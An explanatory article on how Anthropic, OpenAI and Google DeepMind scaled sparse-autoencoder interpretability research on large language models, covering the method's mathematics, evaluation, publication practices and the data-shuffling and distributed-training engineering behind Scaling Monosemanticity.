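# Scaled interpretability programs: how Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind organized the study of large language models' internals

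## What a sparse autoencoder is, and why bigger ones need engineers

Mechanistic interpretability is machine-learning research that tries to explain a neural network's behaviour by working out the computation inside it. Much of the field now studies large language models, networks that learn from very large amounts of text to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word). Developers choose a model's design and training data, but training sets its weights, billions of internal numbers whose meanings nobody specifies.

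For several years, small groups studied the question on small models. Starting in 2023, a few AI companies ran it as an engineering effort on models close to the ones they sell, with large budgets for chips and storage and with software engineers working beside the researchers. Much of that effort went into the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second, far simpler network that breaks the model's internal state into pieces that a person has some chance of understanding.

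### Activations, neurons and superposition

A language model passes each token through a stack of layers. At any point in the stack, its state for that token is a list of numbers called an activation. Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT-4 and Google's Gemma are all transformers, in which two kinds of layer alternate. Attention layers move information from one token to another, and MLP layers (multilayer perceptrons) pass each token's activation through a row of simple units called neurons. Both kinds read from one running vector, the residual stream, and add their output back to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues described this structure in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021). *Talking Heads*, a later study of two language models, found that early layers wrote features into small subspaces of the stream, from which later layers read them. The residual stream is an attractive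 place to study because early layers have no other route to later ones.

In this literature, a feature is a concept that the model represents internally, such as "French text" or "a bug in code". The easiest way to find features, reading one concept off each neuron, rarely works. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. We learn little about what the model is doing from knowing that this neuron is active.

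The usual explanation is superposition, in which the model represents more features than it has dimensions. A space of 512 dimensions has room for only 512 directions at right angles to one another, but for many more that are nearly at right angles. Features stored in these nearly perpendicular directions interfere, because each one looks like a faint trace of several others. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained tiny networks on synthetic data to represent five features of unequal importance in two dimensions. When the features were dense, meaning usually present, the networks kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When the features were sparse, the networks began to store extra ones in directions that were not all at right angles. This worked because features that seldom occur together seldom interfere, and a nonlinear step can filter out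 the little noise that remains. The researchers caution that it is unclear how much of this carries over to real networks.

A neuron can also end up with mixed meanings without superposition. Bricken and colleagues had hoped to train language models without it by forcing very few neurons to be active at a time, but they gave up after finding a counterexample. Suppose a model has one on-off neuron, and four equally common features each call for a different next token. If the neuron responds to only the first feature, the model predicts that case perfectly and otherwise guesses among three tokens, for an average loss of ¾ × ln 3, about 0.82. If it responds to two features, the model always guesses between two tokens, for a loss of ln 2, about 0.69. The mixed neuron gives a lower loss even though nothing is in superposition. Bricken and colleagues therefore left the language model as it was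 and tried to separate its features afterwards.

### The network and its loss

Let x be an activation. An SAE turns x into a longer list f, most of whose entries are zero, and then rebuilds x from f:

f = ReLU(E(x − b) + c)

x̂ = Df + b

E and D are matrices of weights, b and c are lists of constants called biases, and ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. The first line is the encoder. Each entry of f is the value of one latent, a learned unit of the SAE. The second line, the decoder, multiplies each latent's value by that latent's own direction, which is a column of D, and adds up the results. Those columns are the dictionary, and dictionary learning is the general name for finding a large set of directions such that each activation is a sum of a few of them. (A transcoder, a close relative, imitates the computation of an MLP layer instead of rebuilding a single activation.)

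Training adjusts E, D, b and c to make the following loss small, on average, over billions of activations:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f‖₁

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is the sum of the latent values multiplied by λ, a number the researcher picks. Researchers want to limit L0, the average number of latents active on a token, but a count changes in whole steps and so provides no useful gradient for training. They penalize the sum of the values instead. They usually also fix the length of each column of D at one, because otherwise training could lower the penalty by shrinking the latent values and lengthening the columns to match.

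This loss does not measure meaning. Researchers hope that a description of an activation that uses few latents will also be meaningful, with one latent for each feature, but they can check this only after training, by looking at the text on which a latent is active. For this reason, *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) uses "latent" for the learned unit and "feature" for the concept inside the model, whereas Anthropic's papers often call both features.

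Some dictionary learning algorithms are stronger than the SAE. Bricken and colleagues tried several but chose the SAE, partly because it scales easily to very large datasets and partly because they worried that a stronger method might recover features the language model itself cannot use.

### A worked example

In a small example, the activation is x = (4.0, 1.2, 0.8, 1.0) and the SAE has eight latents. To keep the arithmetic short, b is zero and the encoder uses the same eight directions as the decoder, although the two can differ in practice.

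| Latent | Direction | Match with x | Bias | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0, 0, 0) | 4.0 | −1.0 | 3.0 |
| 2 | (0, 1, 0, 0) | 1.2 | −2.0 | 0 |
| 3 | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0.8 | −2.0 | 0 |
| 4 | (0, 0, 0, 1) | 1.0 | −2.0 | 0 |
| 5 | (½, ½, ½, ½) | 3.5 | −1.5 | 2.0 |
| 6 | (½, ½, −½, −½) | 1.7 | −2.0 | 0 |
| 7 | (½, −½, ½, −½) | 1.3 | −2.0 | 0 |
| 8 | (½, −½, −½, ½) | 1.5 | −2.0 | 0 |

The match is the dot product, which is the sum of the two lists' position-by-position products. The encoder then adds the bias, and ReLU sets any negative result to zero. Two latents are nonzero, so L0 on this token is 2. The decoder computes 3 × (1, 0, 0, 0) + 2 × (½, ½, ½, ½) = (4, 1, 1, 1). The differences from x are 0, 0.2, −0.2 and 0, and the squared error is 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.08.

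The bias column shows the effect of interference. Latent 5 at a value of 2 adds (1, 1, 1, 1) to the activation, which by itself would give latent 1 a match of 1.0. The bias of −1.0 cancels that match.

Latents 1 to 4 could also represent the same activation by copying its four numbers, with no error and an L0 of 4. With λ at 0.1, the loss is 0.08 + 0.1 × 5 = 0.58 for the two-latent version and 0.1 × 7 = 0.70 for the copy, so training pushes the SAE towards the two-latent version. With λ at 0.01, the losses are 0.13 and 0.07, so training pushes it towards the copy. Much of the work of training early SAEs went into finding a λ that gave a useful balance between accuracy and sparsity.

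The penalty also shrinks the latents' values. For these two directions, 3 and 2 fit x best, but with λ at 0.1 the loss is lowest at about 2.97 and 1.97, because smaller values reduce the penalty. To address this shrinkage, OpenAI used TopK, which drops the penalty and keeps only the k largest latents, and Google DeepMind used JumpReLU, which sets each latent to zero when it is below its own threshold.

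A latent should be inactive on most tokens, but one that has stopped activating on any token is dead, and the compute spent on it is wasted. With a plain ReLU, a dead latent has little chance of recovering, because a unit that outputs zero gives training no signal about how to change its encoder weights. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) found that up to 90% of latents died without countermeasures. Bricken and colleagues periodically reset dead latents to point at activations that the SAE was reconstructing badly. Published shares of dead latents are hard to compare directly because the definitions differ. Gao and colleagues call a latent dead after 10 million tokens without activation, while Bricken and colleagues waited 12,500 training steps, or about 100 million tokens. Latents that still activate may also be useless. Bricken and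 colleagues found a cluster of latents that activated on roughly one token in ten million, and they could interpret almost none of them.

### Two measures of quality

The first common measure is the fraction of variance unexplained, which is the SAE's squared error divided by the squared error of a baseline that always predicts the average activation. If the average in the toy case is zero at every position, the baseline's error is 4.0² + 1.2² + 0.8² + 1.0² = 19.08, and the SAE leaves 0.08 / 19.08, about 0.4%, unexplained. Real evaluations average over many tokens.

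A small error can still matter if it removes a difference that a later layer depends on. In x the second number exceeds the third by 0.4, but in the rebuilt vector they are equal. The second measure tests for such damage by splicing the reconstruction into the language model. Researchers run the model, replace the activation with its reconstruction partway through, let the remaining layers finish, and record how much worse the model predicts the next token, measured as a rise in loss. Lieberum and colleagues found this rise consistently higher for SAEs on the residual stream than for SAEs on single attention or MLP layers, even where the unexplained variance was about the same. They conjecture that this is because the residual stream is the bottleneck between layers, whereas one layer's output is a small part of what passes through.

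The raw rise in loss is hard to interpret. Earlier papers compared it with the loss after setting the activation to zero, but Gao and colleagues point out that zeroing the residual stream damages the model so much that even a poor SAE looks good by comparison. They prefer to estimate how much pretraining compute it would take to train a model with the same loss as the one with the SAE spliced in.

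Both measures assess fidelity, not whether a person can understand the latents. Gao and colleagues point out that an SAE with unlimited latents, only one active at a time, could reconstruct every activation perfectly by giving each its own latent, but would explain nothing. Lieberum and colleagues write that the field has no agreed measure of an SAE's quality.

### Where the engineering comes in

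The need for large teams starts with an SAE's width, even though an SAE has only two layers and a loss that fits on one line. Each latent needs a row of the encoder and a column of the decoder, so the number of weights is about twice the number of latents times the length of the activation. The toy SAE has 64 weights. Bricken and colleagues studied an MLP layer with 512 neurons and about 131,000 weights. Their widest dictionary had 131,072 latents and some 134 million weights, roughly a thousand times as many as the layer it was meant to explain.

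Gao and colleagues trained SAEs on a series of models that share GPT-4's design and found that, with the number of active latents fixed, a larger model needs more latents to reach the same error. Wider SAEs also need more training data. On GPT-4, the number of tokens needed for training to converge grew roughly as the number of latents to the power 0.65. At that rate, ten times the latents would take about 4.5 times the tokens. Total computation would rise around 45-fold, because the encoder compares every token with every latent.

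The training data are also hard to store and shuffle. A language model trains on token numbers of a few bytes each, but an SAE trains on activations, which are long vectors. Lieberum and colleagues needed about 100 TiB of disk to store 8 billion activations from one site in one layer of Gemma 2 9B, a mid-sized open model, or nearly 14 kilobytes per token. According to Anthropic's *The engineering challenges of scaling interpretability* (2024), the interpretability team's training data at first fitted on a single GPU but had grown to 100 TB, at one kilobyte per data point, by the time of *Towards Monosemanticity*. (That paper describes a dataset of 10 billion vectors, which would take up only 10 TB at that size, so the larger figure presumably covers more than the published runs.) The team must also shuffle all of the data, since an SAE can learn spurious patterns if it receives activations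 in their original order.

Activations also have to be read from disk quickly. A deep language model does so much arithmetic on each token that the disks have plenty of time to fetch the next one, but an SAE does very little on each activation. On eight of Google's TPU chips, Lieberum and colleagues could process a batch of 4,096 activations through an SAE with 131,000 latents in 45 milliseconds. If the activations come from Gemma 2 9B, the disks have to deliver more than a gigabyte every second to keep the chips busy. That rate is for one SAE, and a project may train hundreds.

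Shallowness also causes trouble once an SAE outgrows a single chip. One standard way to spread a large network over many machines is to give each machine a few consecutive layers, but this doesn't help with an SAE, which has only two layers. Gao and colleagues had to split the weight matrices into pieces, a technique called sharding, and used 512 pieces for their largest SAE. They estimate that a naive implementation at that size could have run ten times slower.

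Anthropic claimed in a recruitment post that engineering would be one of the major bottlenecks to progress in interpretability, so it had an interest in saying so. Figures from OpenAI and Google DeepMind still support the claim, at least for sparse autoencoders.

Three laboratories have applied the method to large models. At Anthropic, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) applied it to Claude 3 Sonnet in *Scaling Monosemanticity*. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI applied it to GPT-4, and Lieberum and colleagues at Google DeepMind to the open Gemma 2 models. The projects can be roughly compared by people, compute, storage and dictionary size, though all four measures depend largely on what the laboratories choose to publish. Author lists are a poor guide to the number of people, since the one on *Towards Monosemanticity* includes colleagues who labelled features or commented on the draft.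 Each laboratory chooses its own unit for compute; Google DeepMind reports a share of the compute used to train GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. Storage depends on how many layers a project covers and whether it keeps its activations. Dictionary sizes can mislead the most, although they look the most comparable. OpenAI's 16 million latents belong to a single SAE, while the more than 30 million in *Gemma Scope* are spread over more than 400 SAEs, and many of those latents probably duplicate one another.

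## 2020 to 2023: small models, small teams and long web papers

Sparse autoencoders created the demand for engineers, but the ideas behind them came from a few researchers who studied small networks and published long, interactive web articles.

### From *Distill* to Anthropic

Chris Olah, who worked at Google Brain and OpenAI before co-founding Anthropic, coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" to distinguish his work from methods such as saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an input that most affect a network's output but don't explain the computation in between. In March 2020 he and five co-authors published *Zoom In: An Introduction to Circuits* in *Distill*, an online machine-learning journal known for interactive articles. In this research, a circuit is a group of features and the weights that connect them.

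*Zoom In* opened the Circuits thread, a series that ran until April 2021. Much of it dealt with InceptionV1, an image-recognition network. The researchers found neurons that detect curves and others that detect a boundary between fine and coarse texture, and they traced the curve detectors back through the network's weights. Some neurons were harder to interpret, including one that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

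Olah's team at Anthropic carried the approach over to language models. The first paper on the team's website, the *Transformer Circuits Thread*, was *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, in December 2021. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues could analyse a one-layer transformer that had attention but no MLP, because they could rewrite its computation so that some of its hidden states dropped out. This method fails once the model has an MLP layer, because researchers then have to interpret the neurons. In June 2022 the team tried a new activation function, softmax linear units, which gave more neurons a recognizable meaning but apparently made others harder to understand. In September, *Toy Models of Superposition* proposed dictionary learning as one way to recover a model's features.

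Anthropic later wrote that the 2021 paper and *Toy Models* had "required relatively little engineering". The team had already built a tool, Garcon, for interpretability work on large models, but the main results of both papers came from toy networks.

### *Towards Monosemanticity*

In October 2023 Bricken and colleagues returned to the MLP layer. They chose a transformer with one attention layer and one MLP layer, which they considered the simplest language model that "we profoundly don't understand". They trained two copies, which differed only in their random starting weights, on 100 billion tokens of the Pile, a public text dataset they chose over Anthropic's own data so that others could reproduce the work. Each copy had a residual stream of 128 numbers and an MLP layer of 512 neurons. A model this small probably has fewer features to find than a large one. Because it has no later layers,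 the researchers could also read a latent's effect on the next token almost directly from the weights.

The researchers trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents on 8 billion activations and focused on one with 4,096. On a sample of 100 million tokens, 168 of its latents never activated and another 292 activated on fewer than one token in a million. They excluded both groups, about 11% of the dictionary, before evaluating the rest.

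The researchers closely examined four latents, chosen because they were easy to test. One responds to Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the latent is active. That share rises from 25% when the latent is barely active to 98% when it is strongly active. When they set the latent to zero, the model predicted Arabic text less well. The neuron with the most similar activity responded to a mixture of non-English languages, so anyone who looked only at neurons would have missed the latent. The second copy of the model had a nearly identical latent, with a correlation of 0.91. Across the whole dictionary, the median correlation between a latent and its closest match in the other copy was 0.72, against 0.46 for neurons.

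To judge ordinary latents, co-author Adam Jermyn scored a random set of latents and neurons without knowing which was which. Earlier studies had relied mostly on the texts that activate a neuron most strongly, and on those texts a neuron with several meanings can look as if it has one. Jermyn therefore scored examples from the full range of activation, 412 intervals in all, drawn from 162 latents and neurons. The rubric gave up to 14 points for a specific interpretation that fitted both the activating text and the tokens the unit made more likely. The median score was 12 for latent intervals and 0 for neuron intervals. A score of 0 meant that Jermyn could not form a hypothesis.

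The researchers regarded a score above 8, "very subjectively", as quite interpretable, so at least half of the latent intervals scored above that threshold. The scores apply to intervals of activation, so they cannot be converted into a percentage of latents that a person can understand. They are also the judgments of one person, Jermyn, who had helped write the rubric.

In a larger, automated test, Claude 2 read about 49 examples of a latent's activity and wrote an explanation, then in a separate session used only that explanation to predict the latent's activity on about 60 new snippets. Latents again scored higher than neurons. In another test, Claude used the explanations to judge whether a latent or neuron would make a given token more likely. It was right 74% of the time for latents and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for guessing.

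The researchers also ran a control that weakens the first automated result. They shuffled the weights of the trained transformer, which destroyed what it had learned, and trained an SAE on the scrambled model's activations. The resulting latents had a higher median score for predicted activity than those from the real model. Many responded to a single token, such as "file", which made them easy to describe. Jermyn's scores and the test on output tokens both favoured the real model. A high automated score for predicted activity is therefore poor evidence, on its own, that a latent reflects something the model learned.

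The researchers felt least able to say how much of the layer the dictionary explained. Replacing the layer's activations with the SAE's reconstruction raised the loss 21% as much as deleting the layer did, so they counted 79% as recovered. The widest dictionary recovered 94.5%. They warned that these figures overstate how well the method works, because in informal experiments a transformer trained from scratch with a small MLP layer reached similar percentages. A stricter test would replace the latents' values with those a language model predicts from their written descriptions. They estimated that this would cost $12,500 to $25,000 for 100,000 latents and a single text of 4,096 tokens.

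The size of the dictionary also changed what the researchers found in it. With 512 latents, one responded to base64, a way of writing arbitrary data as letters and digits. With 4,096 there were three. One responded mostly to letters, one mostly to digits, and one to base64 strings that decode into readable text, though the researchers did not see the third pattern at first. With 16,384 there were many more. The researchers called this feature splitting. One of the larger dictionaries had over a hundred latents for the word "the" in different contexts. The model may store "the" in a physics text separately from "the" in a mathematics text, or the sparsity penalty may favour such narrow latents because fewer of them need to be active at once. Bricken and colleagues suspected that the first explanation was at least partly right. If so, a small dictionary is a coarse summary of a larger one,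 and the exact number of latents matters less than they had assumed.

It was uncertain whether the method would work on a commercial model. Bricken and colleagues estimated that an SAE with a dictionary 100 times as wide as a 10,000-neuron MLP layer would need about 20 billion weights. Because many features are rare, the SAE might also need activations from a substantial part of the language model's training text. They thought that training the SAE might even take more compute than training the original model. They had no scaling laws, the formulas that predict how results improve with size and data, so they could not predict how quickly the dictionary would have to grow.

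Bricken and colleagues were still optimistic, partly because large AI companies have experience with problems of scale. They wrote in a summary post that the next main obstacle to interpreting large models was "engineering rather than science". They based this on one very small model, some preliminary results of their own and an outside group's study of a somewhat larger model.

### A parallel study outside the large laboratories

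*Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, by Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, appeared as a preprint in September 2023, a few weeks before Anthropic's paper. The five-author paper reached much the same conclusion. It grew out of informal reports. After *Toy Models*, Lee Sharkey and others trained a sparse autoencoder on a one-layer transformer, and Hoagy Cunningham, Logan Smith and Robert Huben partly replicated the result. Smith then applied the method to a six-layer model, first to an MLP layer and later to the residual stream. Cunningham ran automated interpretation on the latents and found them substantially more interpretable than neurons.

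Bricken and colleagues credited Sharkey's group with focusing on the sparse autoencoder while Anthropic was still exploring it alongside other approaches. The two studies also partly complemented each other. Anthropic had tested individual latents in great detail, but on a one-layer model, so the results might not generalize. The smaller group had used a deeper model, and Bricken and colleagues took its results as evidence that their own latents were not just a peculiarity of one-layer networks.

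*Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), which had five authors, took a conventional route to publication. It was released as a preprint with code for rerunning the experiments, presented as a poster at a NeurIPS workshop that year, and published in peer-reviewed form at ICLR in 2024. The ICLR proceedings list the names in a different order, so the paper is also cited as Huben, Cunningham and colleagues (2024). By May 2024, Hoagy Cunningham had co-authored Anthropic's *Scaling Monosemanticity*.

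### A website in place of a journal

Anthropic's team instead published its work on its own website. Anthropic explains there that interpretability research benefits from interactive articles, which the team would once have submitted to *Distill*. With *Distill* on hiatus, the team followed the example of David Ha, a researcher who had published projects such as *World Models* as their own websites.

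Publishing on the web let Bricken and colleagues include an interactive browser with *Towards Monosemanticity*, covering the latents of 90 dictionaries. For each latent, a reader can see texts that activate it at different strengths, the tokens it makes more or less likely, and how removing it changes the model's predictions. Readers can also sort the latents at random, so anyone who doubts Jermyn's scores can judge a fresh sample.

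The paper also ends with comments from outside researchers, a practice the team adapted from *Distill*. One of them, Neel Nanda, trained an SAE on an open one-layer model and wrote that the core results seemed to replicate. He released two trained SAEs and a tutorial. He also reported that more than half of his latents activated very rarely, and that nearly all of these had learned almost the same encoder direction, which he could not interpret.

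*Towards Monosemanticity* has 24 authors, five of them core contributors. According to its long contributions statement, Trenton Bricken and Adly Templeton did most of the work on the algorithms, Brian Chen built the feature browser, and Tom Henighan took over leadership of the project from Tristan Hume. Shan Carter, a co-author of *Zoom In*, managed the team. The statement also credits people for infrastructure and for experiments that failed, which an ordinary author list would not show.

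Since May 2023 the team has also posted informal updates. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) and *Circuits Updates* (2025), the researchers ask readers to treat the results like a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting. Self-publishing has a clear speed advantage for these updates, because they include minor findings that the team would probably never write up as papers. The advantage is smaller for full papers, since a preprint can reach readers just as quickly.

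Self-publishing also removes the independent editor. For *Towards Monosemanticity*, the Anthropic team invited comments from researchers with whom it had already discussed preliminary results. These commentators could find errors, and Nanda even ran a replication, but none of them could delay publication until the team answered an objection.

Citations of these papers are also inconsistent. The reference list of *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability* (2025) gives a volume, an issue and a DOI (a permanent identifier) for *Zoom In*, but only a web address for *Scaling Monosemanticity*. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (2024) lists *Toy Models* twice, once as a Thread article and once as an arXiv preprint.

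Closed models are a more serious obstacle to checking the work, and publishing in a journal would not remove it. Nanda could test the claims of *Towards Monosemanticity* because he had an open one-layer model to train an SAE on. People outside Anthropic can browse the latents published for Claude 3 Sonnet, but they cannot train their own SAE on the model or test whether a different method would explain it better. Templeton and colleagues also withheld the model's size, left the units off some plots and used a simplified tokenizer, for reasons of safety and competition.

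Anthropic has kept the website going. RSS Parrot's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, an automated relay of the site's feed, lists an update in June 2026 and a full paper on Claude's internal representations on July 6. The team has also begun to post older work on arXiv, where academics expect to find it. *Scaling Monosemanticity* appeared there in May 2026, two years after publication. The team had no fixed rule against arXiv before then, since *Toy Models* was posted there in 2022, the year it came out.

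The arXiv version of *Scaling Monosemanticity* is still dated May 21, 2024, and links to the web version. It adds an abstract, which the original page lacked. In it, Templeton and colleagues acknowledge that their set of latents is incomplete and that they lack rigorous ways to test whether it captures the model's computations. Neither the abstract nor the introduction explains the late deposit. The arXiv version makes the paper easier to cite but still omits the details that Anthropic withheld in 2024.

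## October 2023 to May 2024: building the pipeline for Claude 3 Sonnet

After Bricken and colleagues published *Towards Monosemanticity* in October 2023, the Anthropic team tried its method on much larger models. In January 2024 Anthropic reported dictionaries for an eight-layer transformer and preliminary ones for models with billions of parameters. On May 21 Templeton and colleagues published three dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet, Anthropic's mid-sized commercial model, released eleven weeks earlier. The largest had 33,554,432 latents, 256 times as many as the largest dictionary in *Towards Monosemanticity*.

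Producing a dictionary took a chain of computing jobs that saved Sonnet's activations on text, shuffled them, trained the SAE, and gathered examples for people to inspect. Later jobs needed the output of earlier ones, so the team wrote an orchestrator, a program that starts interdependent jobs on a cluster and tracks their progress. Researchers could also rerun part of the chain without repeating the rest.

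### Collecting the activations

The team recorded activations only in the residual stream halfway through Sonnet. The residual stream has fewer numbers per token than an MLP layer, so an SAE on it takes less compute to train and run. It also adds up the outputs of all earlier layers. Templeton and colleagues suspected that large models spread some features over several layers, and they hoped the sum would combine the parts of each one.

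Anthropic chose the middle of Sonnet because it expected to find abstract features there. Results from the eight-layer model supported this. Latents in that model's last layer mostly responded to simple things such as single tokens, while layers 4 to 6 seemed to hold the most high-level ones, although Anthropic had not counted them carefully.

The text resembled part of Sonnet's pretraining data and contained no images and no conversations in the format that Claude's users see. The team then multiplied all the activations by a single constant, so that the average squared length of an activation vector equalled its number of entries. Without this step, the same sparsity penalty λ would have a stronger effect in one model than in another.

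Anthropic kept the activations in cloud storage, where later jobs could read them without running Sonnet again. Google DeepMind also had to choose between storing activations and regenerating them.

### Shuffling 100 terabytes

An SAE trained on activations in their original order gets long runs of similar ones, and mixing them locally does not always help. *How to shuffle a big dataset*, a post on the trading firm Jane Street's blog, gives the example of a training set with 50,000 pictures of cats followed by 50,000 of dogs. A program that draws at random from a buffer of 10,000 pictures will still train on almost only cats, then almost only dogs.

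The whole dataset therefore has to be shuffled, which is easy only while it fits in one machine's memory. When the dataset outgrew that limit, Anthropic's engineers wrote a quick solution that generated one random ordering of all the data and started K jobs, each responsible for 1/K of the output. Every job read the entire dataset, kept the records that belonged to its share, and wrote them out in the new order.

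The amount of reading grows with the square of the dataset's size, because twice the data needs twice the jobs and each job reads twice as much. If a job can hold 100 GB in memory, then at 100 TB, the size Anthropic had reached by the time of *Towards Monosemanticity*, the scheme needs 1,000 jobs that read 100 TB each, or 100 petabytes in all.

The replacement extended the method in the Jane Street post, which uses two passes. The first deals the records at random into piles small enough to fit in memory, and the second loads each pile and shuffles it. The result is a fair shuffle because the process is equivalent to giving every record a random number between 0 and 1 and sorting by it. With 1,000 piles, dealing out the records amounts to sorting on the first three digits, and shuffling within each pile amounts to sorting on the rest.

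Anthropic repeated the dealing step as often as the data required. In its example, each job loads 100 GB, shuffles it and writes it out as one hundred files of 1 GB. The first files from all the jobs together hold the first hundredth of the final order, the second files hold the next hundredth, and so on. For a dataset of 100 TB, the steps are:

1. The first pass turns one shuffle of 100 TB into 100 separate shuffles of 1 TB.
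2. The second pass turns each of those into 100 shuffles of 10 GB.
3. The third pass loads each 10 GB piece into memory, shuffles it and writes the result.

Each pass reads and writes the data once. The total read is therefore 300 TB, about 330 times less than before, but the amount written triples. The table applies the same assumptions to other sizes.

| Dataset | Jobs in the first scheme | Data read, first scheme | Passes in the new scheme | Data read, new scheme |
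|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 GB | 1 | 100 GB | 1 | 100 GB |
| 1 TB | 10 | 10 TB | 2 | 2 TB |
| 10 TB | 100 | 1 PB | 2 | 20 TB |
| 100 TB | 1,000 | 100 PB | 3 | 300 TB |
| 1 PB | 10,000 | 10,000 PB | 3 | 3 PB |

Anthropic's version differs slightly from Jane Street's original. Jane Street assigns each record to a random pile independently, so the piles vary in size and a program needs spare memory for a large one. Anthropic describes files of equal size, so every job contributes the same amount to each hundredth of the output. This makes some orderings impossible, but it should not harm training, since it spreads each part of the original data slightly more evenly than chance would.

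Jane Street measured its two-pass shuffle at about 1,000 times the speed of fetching records one by one in random order. In a test on 220 million examples in compressed files, the shuffle took about a day, while a random traversal would have taken 2.75 years. This speedup doesn't apply to Anthropic's case, because Anthropic's first scheme already read its data in sequence, and its problem was that it read the same data 1,000 times.

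### Training across many GPUs

The width of Sonnet's residual stream is secret, but for every 1,000 numbers in it, an SAE with 34 million latents needs about 67 billion weights. At four bytes each, these take up some 270 GB, more than any single GPU of the time could hold, and the Adam training algorithm that the team used keeps two more numbers for each weight. Adly Templeton therefore split the SAE's weight matrices across several chips. The natural way to do this is to give each chip a block of latents. Each chip computes the values of its latents and their part of the reconstruction, and the chips add up the parts before measuring the error. According to a summary of a video discussion that Strad posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, Anthropic's researchers considered the mathematics of the SAE simple and the distributed infrastructure the hard part.

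The training method had also changed since *Towards Monosemanticity*, which held each SAE decoder column at length one. In its April 2024 update, Anthropic let the columns take any length and multiplied each latent's value by the length of its column inside the penalty. Shrinking a latent's value and stretching its column to match still doesn't lower the penalty, because the product stays the same. The team believed this was its most important change. A default run now lasted 200,000 steps of 2,048 or 4,096 activations each, for a total of at most about 820 million.

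The team regularly trained a standard set of baseline SAEs, which served as controls for judging such changes and revealed when someone had accidentally broken the code. Reliable baselines mattered because the gains were small, and the researchers were generally excited by any change that consistently lowered the loss by 1%.

Dead latents remained a problem at the largest sizes. In January Anthropic had reported that more than half the latents in a very large SAE could die even when the team periodically reset them. Its remedy, called ghost grads, trained the dead latents to reconstruct the SAE's remaining error, using an exponential function in place of ReLU so that training could still adjust them. This roughly doubled the compute. The team considered it worthwhile because a half-width SAE trained with ghost grads, with every latent alive, takes the same compute as a full-width one trained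 without them, with half its latents dead.

By April the team had dropped both ghost grads and resetting, because fewer than 1% of latents died under the new recipe. It had also widened SAEs to single-digit millions of latents "without issues" on a variety of models. On Sonnet, many more latents died. Templeton and colleagues counted a latent as dead if it was inactive across 10 million tokens, and found that about 2% were dead in the SAE with 1 million latents, 35% in the one with 4 million, and 65% in the one with 34 million. The eightfold increase in width from 4 million to 34 million produced only about 4.3 times as many live latents, 11.7 million against 2.7 million. The largest SAE still multiplied every activation by all 34 million encoder rows, so by the end of training about two thirds of that computation went to dead latents.

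The published work does not establish why. In April the team had warned that its starting weights gave a worse initial reconstruction as SAEs grew, and that this might cause problems in large enough SAEs. Shrinkage caused by the sparsity penalty was another weakness. Anthropic later compared its standard SAEs with two newer designs, TopK and Gated (which separates deciding whether a latent is active from calculating its value), and found both significantly better at balancing accuracy against sparsity.

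### Choosing the settings with scaling laws

A run of this size takes too much compute to repeat many times with different settings, so Templeton and colleagues measured how small runs behaved and extrapolated, much as developers of language models do. With the activation's length and the other settings fixed, the compute for training an SAE is proportional to the number of latents times the number of training steps. The same compute can train an SAE with many latents for a few steps or one with fewer latents for more steps, so the team needed to find the best split for each amount of compute.

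Anthropic compared SAEs by their training loss, with λ fixed at 5, because SAEs with a low loss tended to have interpretable latents and fewer dead ones. It trained SAEs with many combinations of width and training length at a single learning rate, then recorded the lowest loss for each compute budget and the combination that achieved it. It had already tried this procedure on the residual stream of a four-layer model, and had cautioned that the details would probably vary with the model, the layer and the training method.

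On Sonnet, the lowest achievable loss fell roughly as a power law in compute, so each tenfold increase in compute cut it by about the same proportion. The best numbers of latents and training steps also rose as power laws, with latents growing somewhat faster. Since the compute budget is proportional to their product, the two exponents must add up to one. As an illustration, OpenAI found on GPT-4 that the number of training tokens needed grew as the number of latents to the power 0.65, although it measured training to convergence and not the best split of a budget. With that exponent, ten times the compute would allow about four times the latents and 2.5 times the steps.

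The team chose the learning rate last. It tested several rates at the best settings for different compute budgets, found that the best rate fell as a power law in compute, and extrapolated to larger runs. For the SAE with 34 million latents, it used this analysis to set the number of training steps for the chosen budget and to narrow the range of learning rates. It then tried the rates in that range and kept the one with the lowest loss.

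This calculation leaves out the compute needed to run Sonnet and produce the activations. The SAE saw each activation only once, so training for more steps meant collecting, storing and shuffling more of them. Including this work would favour somewhat wider dictionaries and shorter runs than the scaling laws indicate.

The laws also cannot be used to choose λ, because losses computed with different values of λ are not comparable. For an SAE with 131,072 latents on the four-layer model's residual stream, raising λ from 2 to 10 reduced the number of latents active per token from 82 to 9 but increased the normalized reconstruction error from 0.10 to 0.25. Anthropic's researchers chose between such results by judging which latents were most useful in later analysis.

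Even at a fixed λ, dictionaries with nearly the same loss can differ substantially in how many latents they use to describe each token. The April update describes cases in which halving the number of latents and doubling the training time, at the same compute, changed the reconstruction error and the penalty by less than 1% but cut the number of active latents by 30%. The team could therefore use the scaling laws to allocate compute efficiently for lowering the loss, but that allocation was not necessarily the most efficient one for understanding Sonnet.

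### Producing the data behind the feature browser

A trained SAE is a set of matrices, so researchers still need to find out what each latent responds to. For every latent, the team wanted the tokens that activate it most strongly, a random sample of the other tokens that activate it, and the text around each token.

The team drew the examples from 100 million tokens of text in two public collections, the Pile and Common Crawl. With 34 million latents, that makes 3.4 quadrillion pairs of latent and token. Fewer than 300 latents were active on an average token, so the jobs had to find at most about 30 billion nonzero pairs among them. Like the training text, this text lacked conversations in Claude's format, so the examples may not show well what a latent does in a chat.

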